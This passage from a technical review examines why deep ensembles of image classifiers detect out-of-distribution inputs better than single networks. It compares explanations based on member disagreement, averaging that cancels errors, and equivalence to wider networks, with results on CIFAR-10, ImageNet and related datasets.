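Networks with different weights can still make the same predictions, so the argument requires evidence that independently trained networks compute different functions. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared separately initialised networks with varied networks derived from a single training run. To produce the latter, they saved copies of the network during training, moved its final weights in random directions, applied dropout, and drew new weights from Gaussian distributions fitted to the last part of the run.

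On CIFAR-10, networks derived from one run made similar predictions even when their weights were far apart, while separately initialised networks of comparable accuracy disagreed much more. The contrast was greater on harder datasets and with more powerful networks. Fort and colleagues also found paths between two trained networks along which the loss stayed low while the predictions changed, which is direct evidence that many different functions fit the training data. Random initial weights contributed more to the differences than random data order did.

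They then gave the CIFAR-10 networks house numbers from SVHN and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between predictions, which equals MI up to a constant factor:

| Source of the networks | Divergence on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Copies saved during one run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian around one solution | 0.087 |
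| Diagonal Gaussian around one solution | 0.034 |

Fort and colleagues attribute the success of deep ensembles to variety among the networks' predictions, since averaging nearly identical predictions cannot correct overconfidence. According to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), this has become the common explanation. The advantage of training networks from separate starts also grew as Fort and colleagues corrupted the CIFAR-10 images more heavily.

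These results compare kinds of ensemble, but detection depends on how familiar inputs differ from unfamiliar ones. The corrupted images partly provide this comparison, but they still show the ten training classes.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trace the disagreement back to the random initial weights. The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly training on one input changes the network's output for another:

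$$\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x, \theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x', \theta)$$

Each gradient measures how sensitive the output is to every weight $\theta$. If the output at $x'$ is too low by 1, one small step of gradient descent on the squared error raises the output at $x$ by about $\Theta(x, x')$ times the learning rate. The kernel is large when the same weights influence both outputs in the same way.

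In very wide networks, the kernel barely changes during training, so there is a formula for the trained network. With a single training input $x_1$ and target $y$, it is

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + r(x)\,\big(y - f_0(x_1)\big), \qquad r(x) = \frac{\Theta(x, x_1)}{\Theta(x_1, x_1)}$$

where $f_0$ is the network before training. Training removes the error at $x_1$ and carries a share $r(x)$ of that correction over to $x$. At $x_1$ itself the share is 1, so every member outputs $y$ whatever its initial weights were. Elsewhere, the members can differ in their initial output $f_0$ and in the share $r$. With more training inputs, matrices replace the ratio, but the reasoning is the same.

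Kobayashi and colleagues use "functional noise" for differences in the initial output and "kernel noise" for differences in the kernel. They trained 300 small networks on a star-shaped set of points in the plane and mapped how much variance each kind of noise produced.

| Source of variance | Pattern in the plane | As networks get wider |
|---|---|---|
| Functional noise | Follows distance from the data | Remains |
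| Kernel noise | Follows angle to the data | Shrinks in proportion to 1/width |
| Interaction of the two | Follows both | Shrinks in proportion to 1/width |

The full expression also has a correlation term, derived only under a simplifying assumption. In the two-classifier example, all of the disagreement is functional noise, because the gradient of a linear classifier's output does not depend on its weights. Both members therefore have the same kernel and differ only in what remains of their initial outputs.

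To see how each source affects detection, Kobayashi and colleagues built ensembles that had only one source. To isolate kernel noise, they subtracted each network's initial output from its trained output. To isolate functional noise, they gave every member the same trainable starting network and added to each a different random network that they left untrained. The AUROC values below compare these ensembles with standard ones. LSUN contains photographs of scenes, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

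| Network and training data | OoD inputs | Standard | Kernel noise only | Functional noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 97.4% | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 88.4% | 79.1% | 86.4% |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 55.7% | 55.4% | 45.5% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 89.1% | 89.5% | 88.7% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.0% | 89.9% | 89.4% |
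| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 83.0% | 83.1% | 82.7% |

Functional noise alone worked best on MNIST, but in the small convolutional networks its AUROC on SVHN was 45.5%, which is below chance. Disagreement in those networks was measured by the variance of the predictions, so the members tended to disagree less about house numbers than about familiar images. Even the standard ensemble was barely above chance on SVHN. These networks classified only about 60% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so they may have disagreed about many familiar images too.

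The choice of noise made little difference for the much stronger WideResNet. After training with squared error instead of cross-entropy, kernel noise alone raised the AUROC on SVHN from 86.3% to 88.0%. But Kobayashi and colleagues highlight improvements at a lenient significance level of 0.2 and do not claim that the theory's assumptions hold for this network. The analysis still supports the idea that disagreement comes from whatever training leaves undetermined. It also shows that the pattern of disagreement depends on the network's design and initial weights, so disagreement need not rise on every kind of unfamiliar input.

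### Confidence far from the data

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a single classifier of this kind becomes arbitrarily confident as its input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. This well-known result seems to count against using a single network's predictions for detection at all.

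A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input, $f(x) = Vx + a$. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the scaled input $\alpha x$ eventually stays in one region as $\alpha$ grows. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate. If one class has the highest rate, its lead over the others grows without limit and its softmax probability approaches 1.

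The theorem requires that no two rows of $V$ are identical in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. Temperature scaling does not help, because an unlimited lead is still unlimited after it is divided by a fixed number. Radial basis function networks behave differently. The influence of each training input fades with distance, and all $K$ class probabilities approach $1/K$ far from the data.

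An ensemble of ReLU networks can still be uncertain far away. In the limit, each member puts all of its probability on one class, so only the members' votes matter. If a share $v_k$ of the members become certain of class $k$, then

$$\text{confidence} \to \max_k v_k, \qquad D \to 1 - \max_k v_k, \qquad \text{MI} \to -\sum_k v_k \log v_k$$

Here $D$ is the disagreement term. If five fully confident members split three to two, the ensemble's confidence is 0.60 and the MI is 0.67. If all five choose the same class, the confidence is 1 and the MI is zero. Extreme confidence in the individual networks is therefore harmless when they are confident in different classes, as at $(0, 6)$ in the example. The ensemble fails to flag an unfamiliar input when its members extrapolate alike, as at $(9, 0)$. If each newly trained member has a 90% chance of choosing a particular class in some direction, five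 independent members will all choose that class 59% of the time.

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extend the objection to ensembles. They prove, under a similar condition on $V$, that confidence, class variance, entropy and MI all converge to fixed values as a single input feature increases without limit. They conclude that these measures cannot detect OoD inputs reliably. But the theorem does not specify the fixed values. If the members stay split three to two, MI stays at 0.67, which is high enough to flag an input if ID inputs have lower values. Ulmer and Cinà say that the relation between the fixed value and the diversity of the members remains to be explored.

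The networks in real ensembles sometimes extrapolate in the same way. De Mathelin and colleagues trained an ensemble on the "two moons" dataset, two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. Every network divided the plane roughly in half. The upper left and lower right contained no training data, yet the networks agreed there and the ensemble's predictions were certain.

Neither theorem shows how ensembles behave on ordinary OoD images. Pixel values are bounded, so an image can only be so far from the training data, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images. Experiments are needed to show whether networks extrapolate differently on house numbers or on the classes of CIFAR-100.

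### What should be true if the view is right

If disagreement marks unfamiliar inputs, mutual information (MI) should be a good detector on its own, because it leaves out the members' individual uncertainty. In the strongest version of the view, MI should detect OoD inputs at least as well as the members' average entropy, which any single network can estimate. A weaker version requires only that MI improve detection when combined with average entropy.

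Disagreement should also be higher on OoD inputs than on ID inputs with the same average entropy. In the two-classifier example, the members are equally confident at $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 6)$, but MI is zero at the first and 0.68 at the second. Unless the inputs are matched on average entropy, a difference in MI is hard to interpret. Members may disagree more on OoD inputs only because those inputs are difficult, and they may disagree just as much on difficult ID inputs.

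The members' own uncertainty also limits how much they can disagree, since average entropy and MI sum to at most $\log K$. With ten classes and an average entropy of 2.0, MI can be at most 0.30. An OoD input on which every member is uncertain may therefore have low MI even though it is easy to detect. If MI is no higher on OoD inputs than on ID inputs with the same average entropy, disagreement adds nothing beyond the members' own uncertainty, and the ensemble's advantage must have another cause.

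## The view that averaging cancels the detection errors of single networks

Out-of-distribution detection sorts inputs into two groups, and each ensemble member can do this alone, with some mistakes. Xia and Bouganis argue that if separately trained members make mistakes on different inputs, averaging their scores corrects some of those mistakes, much as combining classifiers corrects some wrong labels. Their explanation of the ensemble's advantage does not assume that its members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs.

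Suppose two members agree on the class of every input and give the following confidences to two ID inputs and two OoD inputs.

| Input | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ID) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| B (ID) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| C (OoD) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| D (OoD) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Member 1 is more confident about C than about B, so it puts three of the four ID–OoD pairs in the right order and has an AUROC of 75%. Member 2 is more confident about D than about A and also has an AUROC of 75%. Averaging them puts all four pairs in the right order and raises AUROC to 100%. Because the members never predict different classes, the disagreement term is zero and the confidence gap stays at 0.15. Averaging would not have corrected the mistake if both members had made the same one, so the members have to differ under this view too, but they can differ just as much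 on ID inputs as on OoD inputs.

The main evidence comes from average entropy, the mean of the members' individual entropies, which doesn't measure their disagreement. Xia and Bouganis trained five ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and tested them on nine OoD datasets. Mean AUROC was 86.0% for a single network's entropy and 88.1% for average entropy. Ensemble entropy, which adds mutual information (MI), a measure of disagreement, reached 88.2%, while MI alone did worse than a single network's entropy. Average entropy therefore achieved nearly all of the improvement without measuring disagreement.

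### What Jensen's inequality guarantees

To make the argument formal, Xia and Bouganis turn a detection score $U(x)$ into a probability that the input is OoD:

$$P(\text{OoD} \mid x) = a\,U(x) + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are the same for every member and keep the result between 0 and 1. Averaging the members' scores is then equivalent to averaging their probabilities. If member $m$ gives probability $q_m$ to the correct answer, whether that is ID or OoD, Jensen's inequality states that

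$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} q_m\right) \le -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log q_m$$

The left side is the ensemble's log loss as a detector, and the right side is the average of its members' losses. If two members give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their losses are 0.11 and 1.20, which average 0.65. The ensemble gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, so its loss is 0.51, which is lower than the members' average but much higher than the first member's loss.

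The inequality holds for any members and any score, including useless ones. It also applies to log loss, but researchers usually judge detectors by AUROC and FPR95, which can get worse when log loss improves. Suppose one member gives two ID inputs OoD probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, and two OoD inputs 0.3 and 0.4, for an AUROC of 100%. A second member gives the same ID inputs 0.1 and 0.9 and the same OoD inputs 0.2 and 0.3, for an AUROC of 50%. The averaged probabilities are 0.10 and 0.55 for the ID inputs and 0.25 and 0.35 for the OoD inputs. Their AUROC is 50%, below the members' mean of 75%, because the second member's large error on one ID input outweighs the first member's small but correct differences. Averaging probably lowers AUROC in this way less often when members share a design and training method, since their scores should have similar scales.

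The formal argument also applies only to averages of the members' own scores, such as average entropy, and not to ensemble entropy, which also depends on how the members' predictions differ.

### The average member and the best member

In *Agree to Disagree*, Wang and Wang (2025) reject Jensen's inequality as an explanation of why ensembles classify better. The inequality holds for any collection of networks, so by that reasoning any networks would be worth combining. They argue that the members' average loss has no practical meaning and that an ensemble is useful only if it beats its best member. With the usual losses, an ensemble can't do this on a single input, because at least one member gives the correct class a probability at least as high as the average. It can beat all of its members only over a whole dataset, where different members do best on different inputs.

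To explain why this happens, Wang and Wang trained 100 networks for each of 30 combinations of architecture, width and dataset, and looked at the probability each network gave to the correct class of each test image. The probabilities for individual images differed between networks, but their overall distribution was almost the same for every network. Wang and Wang compared 4,950 pairs of networks using a statistical test on 1,000 images and found hardly any significant differences between the distributions. They call this similarity "distributional equivalence".

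If the distributions are identical, all members have the same mean loss, so the best member is no better than the average one. If the loss is also convex, as Wang and Wang's theorem requires, Jensen's inequality implies that the ensemble is at least as good as its best member. One step of their published proof applies the inequality in the wrong direction, but the result still follows from the equal losses and the inequality in its usual direction.

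Someone who trains a single network with an arbitrary seed can expect the detection performance of an average ensemble member. Training several networks and keeping the best detector doesn't avoid this, because the best one cannot be identified without examples of the OoD inputs it will face. An ensemble that beats its average member is therefore a real improvement, though a smaller one than an ensemble that beats every member.

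Xia and Bouganis report single-network results as means over the five ensemble members, with a range of two standard deviations either side. None of five values can lie further than that from their mean, so an ensemble that scores above the range must have beaten every member. On iNaturalist, single networks using energy had a mean AUROC of 90.8%, with a range of ±0.4, while the ensemble reached 92.4%. By the same reasoning, the ensemble also beat all five members on OpenImage-O, Caltech-45 (pictures of everyday objects) and Near-ImageNet-200 (other ImageNet classes that resemble the training classes). Jensen's inequality does not guarantee any of these results.

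### Averaging the energy score

If averaging cancels detection errors, a better score for single networks should also make a better ensemble. Xia and Bouganis tested this with energy:

1. Train a deep ensemble of $M$ members. They used five.
2. For a new input, compute each member's energy from its own logits.
3. Average the $M$ energies.
4. Accept the input as ID if the average is below a threshold, for example one that accepts 95% of held-out ID inputs.
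5. Predict the class of an accepted input from the averaged probabilities, as usual.

Step 3 averages finished scores, so the result leaves out disagreement, unlike the energy of averaged logits.

The results are means over the nine OoD datasets:

| Score | AUROC, single | AUROC, ensemble | FPR95, single | FPR95, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 84.47% | 86.67% | 66.55% | 63.53% |
| Entropy, averaged over members | 85.98% | 88.07% | 62.12% | 57.48% |
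| Energy, averaged over members | 88.56% | 90.16% | 47.71% | 43.38% |

Averaging improved every score, and averaged energy gave the best mean result. But the choice of score mattered more than the number of networks. A single network using energy had a higher mean AUROC than five networks using average entropy, with about a fifth of the computation.

Averaging did not remove weaknesses that the members shared. On Near-ImageNet-200, energy was worse than entropy both for single networks (76.0% against 78.2%) and after averaging over members (77.6% against 79.8%).

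### Equally accurate networks can be very different detectors

Wang and Wang's condition, that all members perform equally well, often fails for detection. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five DenseNet121 networks on ImageNet-1K with different seeds. The networks' accuracies were all between 74.25% and 74.46%, but their FPR95 on iNaturalist with the RankFeat detector ranged from 46.58% to 84.70%. RankFeat arranges a network's internal features as a matrix, removes the largest component and computes energy from the resulting logits.

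RankFeat is an extreme case. On the same dataset, FPR95 ranged only from 55.7% to 61.0% for confidence and from 52.9% to 60.9% for energy. But Fang and colleagues found an even larger difference among ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. With the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes, FPR95 on a set of scene images was 4.5% for one network and 85.5% for another.

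Such variation can reverse the ranking of two detectors. On iNaturalist, energy beat RankFeat by more than 30 percentage points of FPR95 in one DenseNet, while RankFeat won by 14 points in another. The variation could also be a problem for studies that compare training strategies. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), for instance, evaluates 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, one per training strategy, so part of any difference between two strategies may be due to the seed.

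Fang and colleagues then built ensembles, averaging either logits or features depending on the detector. The table gives AUROC averaged over four OoD datasets, for single DenseNets and for ensembles of four. The last column gives the standard deviation between single networks, also averaged over the datasets. GradNorm measures the size of the gradient of a loss that compares the prediction with equal probabilities for all classes.

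| Detector | Method of averaging | Single | Four networks | Variation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Logits | 82.1% | 83.7% | 0.4 |
| Energy | Logits | 86.6% | 89.0% | 0.6 |
| GradNorm | Logits, then gradient sizes | 75.9% | 79.2% | 1.7 |
| RankFeat | Logits after removing a component in each network | 85.8% | 91.3% | 3.4 |
| Mahalanobis | Features | 67.6% | 76.2% | 3.5 |

Fang and colleagues argue that RankFeat and Mahalanobis improved more because these detectors use features, which contain more information than logits. That explanation fits RankFeat poorly, because they averaged RankFeat's logits. Error cancelling may also explain the larger improvements, since the detectors that varied most between seeds improved most.

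The pattern did not hold for transformers, which have a different design. When Fang and colleagues combined three transformer networks in pairs, Energy's AUROC rose from 73.9% to 79.3%. RankFeat's rose less, from 78.5% to 82.7%, even though it varied more than three times as much between seeds. Variation in AUROC is only an indirect sign of how many errors can cancel, because two networks can have the same AUROC and make mistakes on different inputs.

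Averaging did not always beat the best member. On SUN, a set of scene photographs, the best single DenseNet had a RankFeat AUROC of 92.0%, while ensembles of four averaged 91.5%. Fang and colleagues combined two networks of different designs, both trained on CIFAR-10, and used energy as the score. On the house numbers of SVHN, their ensemble also fell short of the stronger network, scoring 95.6% when the two networks scored 88.4% and 96.4%. On photographs from Places365, where the networks were about equally good (89.6% and 90.2%), the ensemble beat both with 91.8%. This pattern fits the argument about average and best members.

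### How quickly the errors cancel

A simple model shows why the first few members help most. Suppose that each network's score for an input is the sum of two parts, one that all networks trained the same way have in common and one that is specific to the network. Averaging leaves the common part unchanged and divides the variance of the specific part by $M$. If the scores of ID and OoD inputs follow normal distributions with equal variance, then

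$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\,(s^2 + e^2/M)}}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the mean scores of the two groups, $s^2$ is the variance of the common part, $e^2$ is the variance of the specific part, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Adding members removes the effect of $e^2$ but not of $s^2$, so an OoD input that every network mistakes for a familiar one remains a problem in an ensemble of any size.

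The DenseNet results of Fang and colleagues fit this model. With energy on iNaturalist, AUROC was 89.1% for one network and 90.9% for two. From those values, the formula predicts 91.5% for three and 91.8% for four, and the measured values were 91.5% and 91.6%. The model predicts a limit of about 93% as more networks are added. But Fang and colleagues computed energy from averaged logits, so disagreement between networks may also have contributed to the improvement. The fit does not rule out this explanation, because the effect of disagreement also levels off as networks are added.

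### The accuracy theorem of Fang and colleagues

Fang and colleagues also offer a theorem, Proposition 1, in support of ensembles. It states that an ensemble has a smaller "gap" between ID and OoD data than its members do on average. This gap concerns accuracy, so a smaller one is better, whereas detection by confidence benefits from a large confidence gap. For a classifier $g$, it is

$$\mathcal{G}(g) = \left|\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{accuracy on OoD}\big) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{accuracy on ID}\big)\right|$$

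The theorem covers linear classifiers for two classes whose inputs form Gaussian clouds centred on opposite sides of the origin. In the OoD data, the constant $\alpha$ rescales the original centres, the displacement $\delta$ moves them in some other direction, and $\gamma$ can make the clouds wider or narrower. Every input still belongs to one of the two classes, since otherwise accuracy would have no meaning. The theorem therefore concerns covariate shift and doesn't address the detection of new classes.

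Even in this setting, the proof requires the members' weight vectors to have nearly the same length and direction. Such members make nearly identical predictions, so averaging them changes very little. Without that requirement, the inequality can fail. A classifier's gap is proportional to the absolute cosine of the angle between its weight vector and the displacement $\delta$. If two equally long weight vectors lie 45° to either side of $\delta$, each has an absolute cosine of 0.71. Their sum points along $\delta$, so its cosine is 1 and the ensemble's gap is larger than either member's. The measured improvements in detection are much better evidence for ensembles than this theorem.

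### Where to average, and how to combine different scores

An ensemble can combine its members before or after computing the detection score. Fang and colleagues compared their method, which averages logits, with ZODE, which scores each network separately, converts each score to a p-value (roughly the share of ID inputs that look at least as unusual), and then combines the p-values. With energy as the score and four DenseNets, averaging logits gave an FPR95 of 50.6% and ZODE 56.8%, but their AUROCs were close (89.0% and 88.7%). With confidence as the score, averaging logits had the better FPR95 (64.1% against 66.1%), but ZODE had the better AUROC (84.7% against 83.8%). Combining p-values differs from averaging scores, so these results don't show whether averaging logits is better than averaging energies, the method Xia and Bouganis used.

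*COOkeD* (2025) compares the two orders in an ensemble of an ordinary image classifier and two classifiers that use CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. In far-OoD detection, averaging the classifiers' separate confidences consistently gave the worst results. The paper attributes this to losing information about how the classifiers disagree, and uses the entropy of the averaged probabilities instead. This is evidence that error cancelling does not explain the whole benefit of averaging networks. However, classifiers of different kinds may also have confidences on different scales, and they probably disagree in other ways than networks that differ only in their seeds. For the five ResNet-50 networks of Xia and Bouganis, average entropy and ensemble entropy were almost equally good.

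*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) reports that going from five to ten ensemble members raised the AUROC of a method called CreWra on all five OoD datasets, by between 0.7 and 1.0 percentage points. CreWra uses an ensemble's predictions to build a set of plausible probability distributions for each input. Differences between members may affect the size of that set, so the improvement could come from disagreement, error cancelling or both.

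Different scores computed from the same network can also make different mistakes, so detectors can be combined without training more networks. Rakotoarivony (2025), in *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, multiplies several recent scores together. One factor doubles the result when the class predicted from the logits matches the class whose average features are nearest to the input's. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1K, the two predictions agreed for 90% of ID inputs but only 43% of inputs from iNaturalist. With BiT, a large convolutional network, the combined score had a mean FPR95 of 27.6% on four OoD datasets, about six points better than the best existing method in the comparison.

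Rakotoarivony also proves that the difference between the mean score on ID inputs and the mean score on OoD inputs is at least as large for the product of several scores as for the best individual score. The proof assumes that the scores vary together at least as strongly on ID inputs as on OoD inputs, and a larger difference in means does not guarantee a better AUROC or FPR95. The measured results are stronger support for combining scores, but they come from single networks. It is an open question whether averaging such a combined score over several networks would improve it as much as averaging improved energy.

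## The view that one larger network would do as well

An ensemble of five networks has five times as many weights as one member, and a single larger network could have just as many. Abe and colleagues accept that ensembles are more accurate and more uncertain on shifted data than their individual members, but argue that a single larger network that predicts equally well has the same benefits. If they are right, disagreement between members offers no special benefit, and the choice between an ensemble and a larger network depends on cost and convenience.

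### Improvement image by image

Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4, a network of the same depth with wider layers. The ensemble and the wide network had almost the same Brier scores, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images collected by the original CIFAR-10 procedure. The researchers also calculated how much each improved on the Brier score of one ResNet-18 for each image. The improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, so the ensemble and the wide network tended to improve on the single ResNet-18 for the same images.

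Part of this correlation is automatic, because both improvements are measured from the same ResNet-18 score, and an image on which that network does badly leaves room for both models to improve. If the scores of the three models were unrelated and had equal variance, the correlation would still be 0.5. The control comparisons are therefore more informative. Abe and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a second single network, or the wide network with a second ensemble, and found no significant change in the pattern of improvements in any comparison. This doesn't prove that the patterns are equal, and one replacement network was less accurate than the network it was paired with (92.8% against 94.3%). Still, the ensemble seems to resemble the wide network about as closely as two single networks resemble each other.

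The variance of the members' predictions equals the ensemble's improvement in Brier score. Abe and colleagues therefore interpret disagreement among the members as an estimate of how much a larger network would help on an input, rather than, as is usual, a sign of what training left undetermined.

They matched the two models on performance, not on size. If every layer of the wide network is four times as wide as in a ResNet-18, the network has about sixteen times as many weights, because each layer has four times as many inputs and four times as many outputs. That would make it about four times as large as the whole ensemble.

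### One line for single networks and ensembles

An ensemble could still cope better than a single network when the images change. Abe and colleagues tested this using effective robustness. Single networks often lie close to a line when accuracy on shifted data is plotted against accuracy on ID data. A model is effectively robust only if it does better on the shifted data than this line predicts from its ID accuracy.

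They fitted separate lines to single networks and to ensembles of four. The shifted datasets included CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its images from ImageNet, and ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet. The table gives the fits for classification error, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the line explains.

| Data | Models | Number | Fitted coefficient | $R^2$ |
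|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | Single networks | 54 | 0.029 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | Ensembles | 380 | 0.039 | 0.848 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | Single networks | 93 | 0.105 | 0.994 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | Ensembles | 274 | 0.101 | 0.995 |

The ImageNet lines are nearly identical. On CIFAR-10, the coefficients differ by about a third, but the one for single networks has a standard error of 0.006, so the difference could be due to chance. In the plots, ensembles and single networks overlap on both datasets. The same is true for the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood, and for ensembles that combine different network designs.

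The ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks lies on the same line as the wide network. It had an accuracy of 94.26% on CIFAR-10 and 86.10% on CIFAR-10.1, while the wide network had 94.28% and 86.26%. The evidence on calibration is less clear. Expected calibration error on ID data did not predict its value on shifted data well, and by this measure ensembles showed some effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1, but not on CINIC-10 or ImageNetV2.

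The main limit of these tests is that all of the shifted datasets keep the training classes, because accuracy and the Brier score have no meaning for new ones. A further test by Abe and colleagues, which holds the members' average uncertainty fixed, has the same limit. Extending their conclusion to detection requires assuming that equally accurate models detect new classes equally well. This is doubtful for some detectors, since Fang and colleagues found large differences in detection between DenseNets of almost equal accuracy.

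### Why averaging can resemble widening

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, offer a theoretical explanation that covers every input, familiar or not. They study random-feature models, which are simplified networks of the form

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \theta_i\,\phi(\omega_i, x)$$

Each feature $\phi(\omega_i, x)$ could be a ReLU unit with random weights $\omega_i$. Training changes only the output weights $\theta_i$. The models predict numbers instead of classes, and they are overparameterised, meaning they have more features $D$ than training examples $N$. Many settings of $\theta$ then fit the training data exactly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the smallest one. The members of an ensemble share their training data but draw different random features.

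With a single training input $x_1$ and target $y$, the trained model is

$$h(x) = y\,\frac{\sum_i \phi(\omega_i, x)\,\phi(\omega_i, x_1)}{\sum_i \phi(\omega_i, x_1)^2}$$

As $D$ grows, the averages over features approach their expected values, and the prediction approaches that of an infinitely wide model:

$$h_\infty(x) = y\,\frac{k(x, x_1)}{k(x_1, x_1)}, \qquad k(x, x') = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\phi(\omega, x)\,\phi(\omega, x')\big]$$

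The main theorem of Dern and colleagues is that an infinite ensemble of overparameterised models makes exactly the same prediction at every input as one infinitely wide model. A narrower model differs from an infinitely wide one only because of the particular features it drew. Widening the model reduces this random error by averaging over more features, and ensembling reduces it by averaging over more models. Earlier proofs assumed Gaussian features, but the new theorem requires only that the features have no very heavy tails and that their values on the training inputs form a matrix of full rank.

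These conditions are too weak for exact equality, because the average of several ratios generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Suppose the training target is 1, and each feature's values at the training and test inputs are equally likely to be (1, 2) or (2, −1). The infinitely wide model predicts 0, because the products 2 and −2 cancel. A model with two features predicts 2 with probability 1/4, 0 with probability 1/2 and −0.5 with probability 1/4, so an infinite ensemble of such models predicts 0.375. The difference shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/D$ and is only about 0.002 with 200 features, so the theorem is a good approximation for wide members. In an experiment with six training points, Dern and colleagues could see no difference between the average of 10,000 ReLU models and the infinitely wide model.

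The two approaches are also close when the number of features is limited. Averaging $M$ members divides the variance of the prediction by $M$, and making one model $M$ times as wide has about the same effect. With $D$ Gaussian features and $N$ training examples, the variance of one model is proportional to $1/(D - N - 1)$. For 12 training examples, four members with 200 features each have a variance proportional to 1/748, compared with 1/787 for one model with 800 features. The single model's advantage is larger when the members are barely overparameterised. With 100 training examples and four members of 120 features each, the ensemble's variance is about five times that of the single model.

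Dern and colleagues also compared small neural networks trained on 12,000 examples. Ensembles and single networks with the same total number of parameters had similar prediction errors.

### What the members' variance then measures

If the members' predictions average out to those of the infinitely wide model, their variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[h(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h(x) - h_\infty(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

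The variance therefore measures how much a prediction would change, on average, if an infinitely wide model replaced an ensemble member. Abe and colleagues interpreted their experiments in the same way.

With Gaussian features, the variance is also proportional to the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model whose uncertainty at an input depends on how well the training inputs determine the prediction there. This proportionality generally fails for other features. Dern and colleagues found that the two variances differed substantially with ReLU features, and they conclude that ensemble variance does not generally correspond to any conventional notion of uncertainty.

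The variance may still be useful for detection. If predictions depend more strongly on width for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, high variance will flag the unfamiliar ones regardless of its Bayesian interpretation. The theorem shows only that a single wide model can replace the ensemble's average prediction. Such a model can't supply the variance, because it has no members to compare.

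### Where real classifiers depart from the theory

The theory keeps features fixed at random values, whereas real networks learn them, and Dern and colleagues acknowledge that random-feature models cannot fully explain how neural networks behave. The theory also assumes that members fit the training data exactly, with little or no penalty on large weights. For a small penalty $\lambda$, the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide model differ by at most $C\lambda$, but the constant $C$ could be large. The result also depends on overparameterisation, because when members have fewer features than training examples, averaging acts like an additional penalty on large weights, with a strength that depends on the members' width. ReLU features fail the full-rank condition, but it holds for smooth functions that approximate ReLU arbitrarily closely.

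The theorem concerns averages of raw outputs, whereas a deep ensemble for classification normally averages probabilities. In the earlier example of two members that favour different classes, averaging probabilities gave a confidence of 0.55 and averaging logits gave 0.91. So even if the theorem held for logits, disagreement between members could make a deep ensemble less confident than the equivalent wide network.

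### Ensembles and larger networks on new classes

Fang and colleagues compared ensembles with single larger networks on new classes, using similar total numbers of parameters. They compared three ResNet-18 networks (33.5 million parameters in total) with one WideResNet-28-10 (36.5 million) for CIFAR-10, and three DenseNet121 networks (23.9 million) with one ResNet-50 (25.6 million) for ImageNet-1K. The AUROCs below use energy as the score. Like LSUN, SUN and Places, iSUN consists of scene photographs.

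| Training data | OoD inputs | Three smaller networks | One larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 96.6% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | iSUN | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 91.0% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 91.1% | 90.5% |
| ImageNet-1K | iNaturalist | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-1K | SUN | 88.0% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet-1K | Places | 85.9% | 84.8% |
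| ImageNet-1K | Textures | 89.5% | 86.0% |

The larger network was clearly better on house numbers (SVHN), but the ensemble did better on all four ImageNet datasets. With GradNorm as the detector, however, the ResNet-50 had the higher AUROC on three of those four. None of the datasets contains near-OoD inputs, and Fang and colleagues did not match the models on accuracy or computation.

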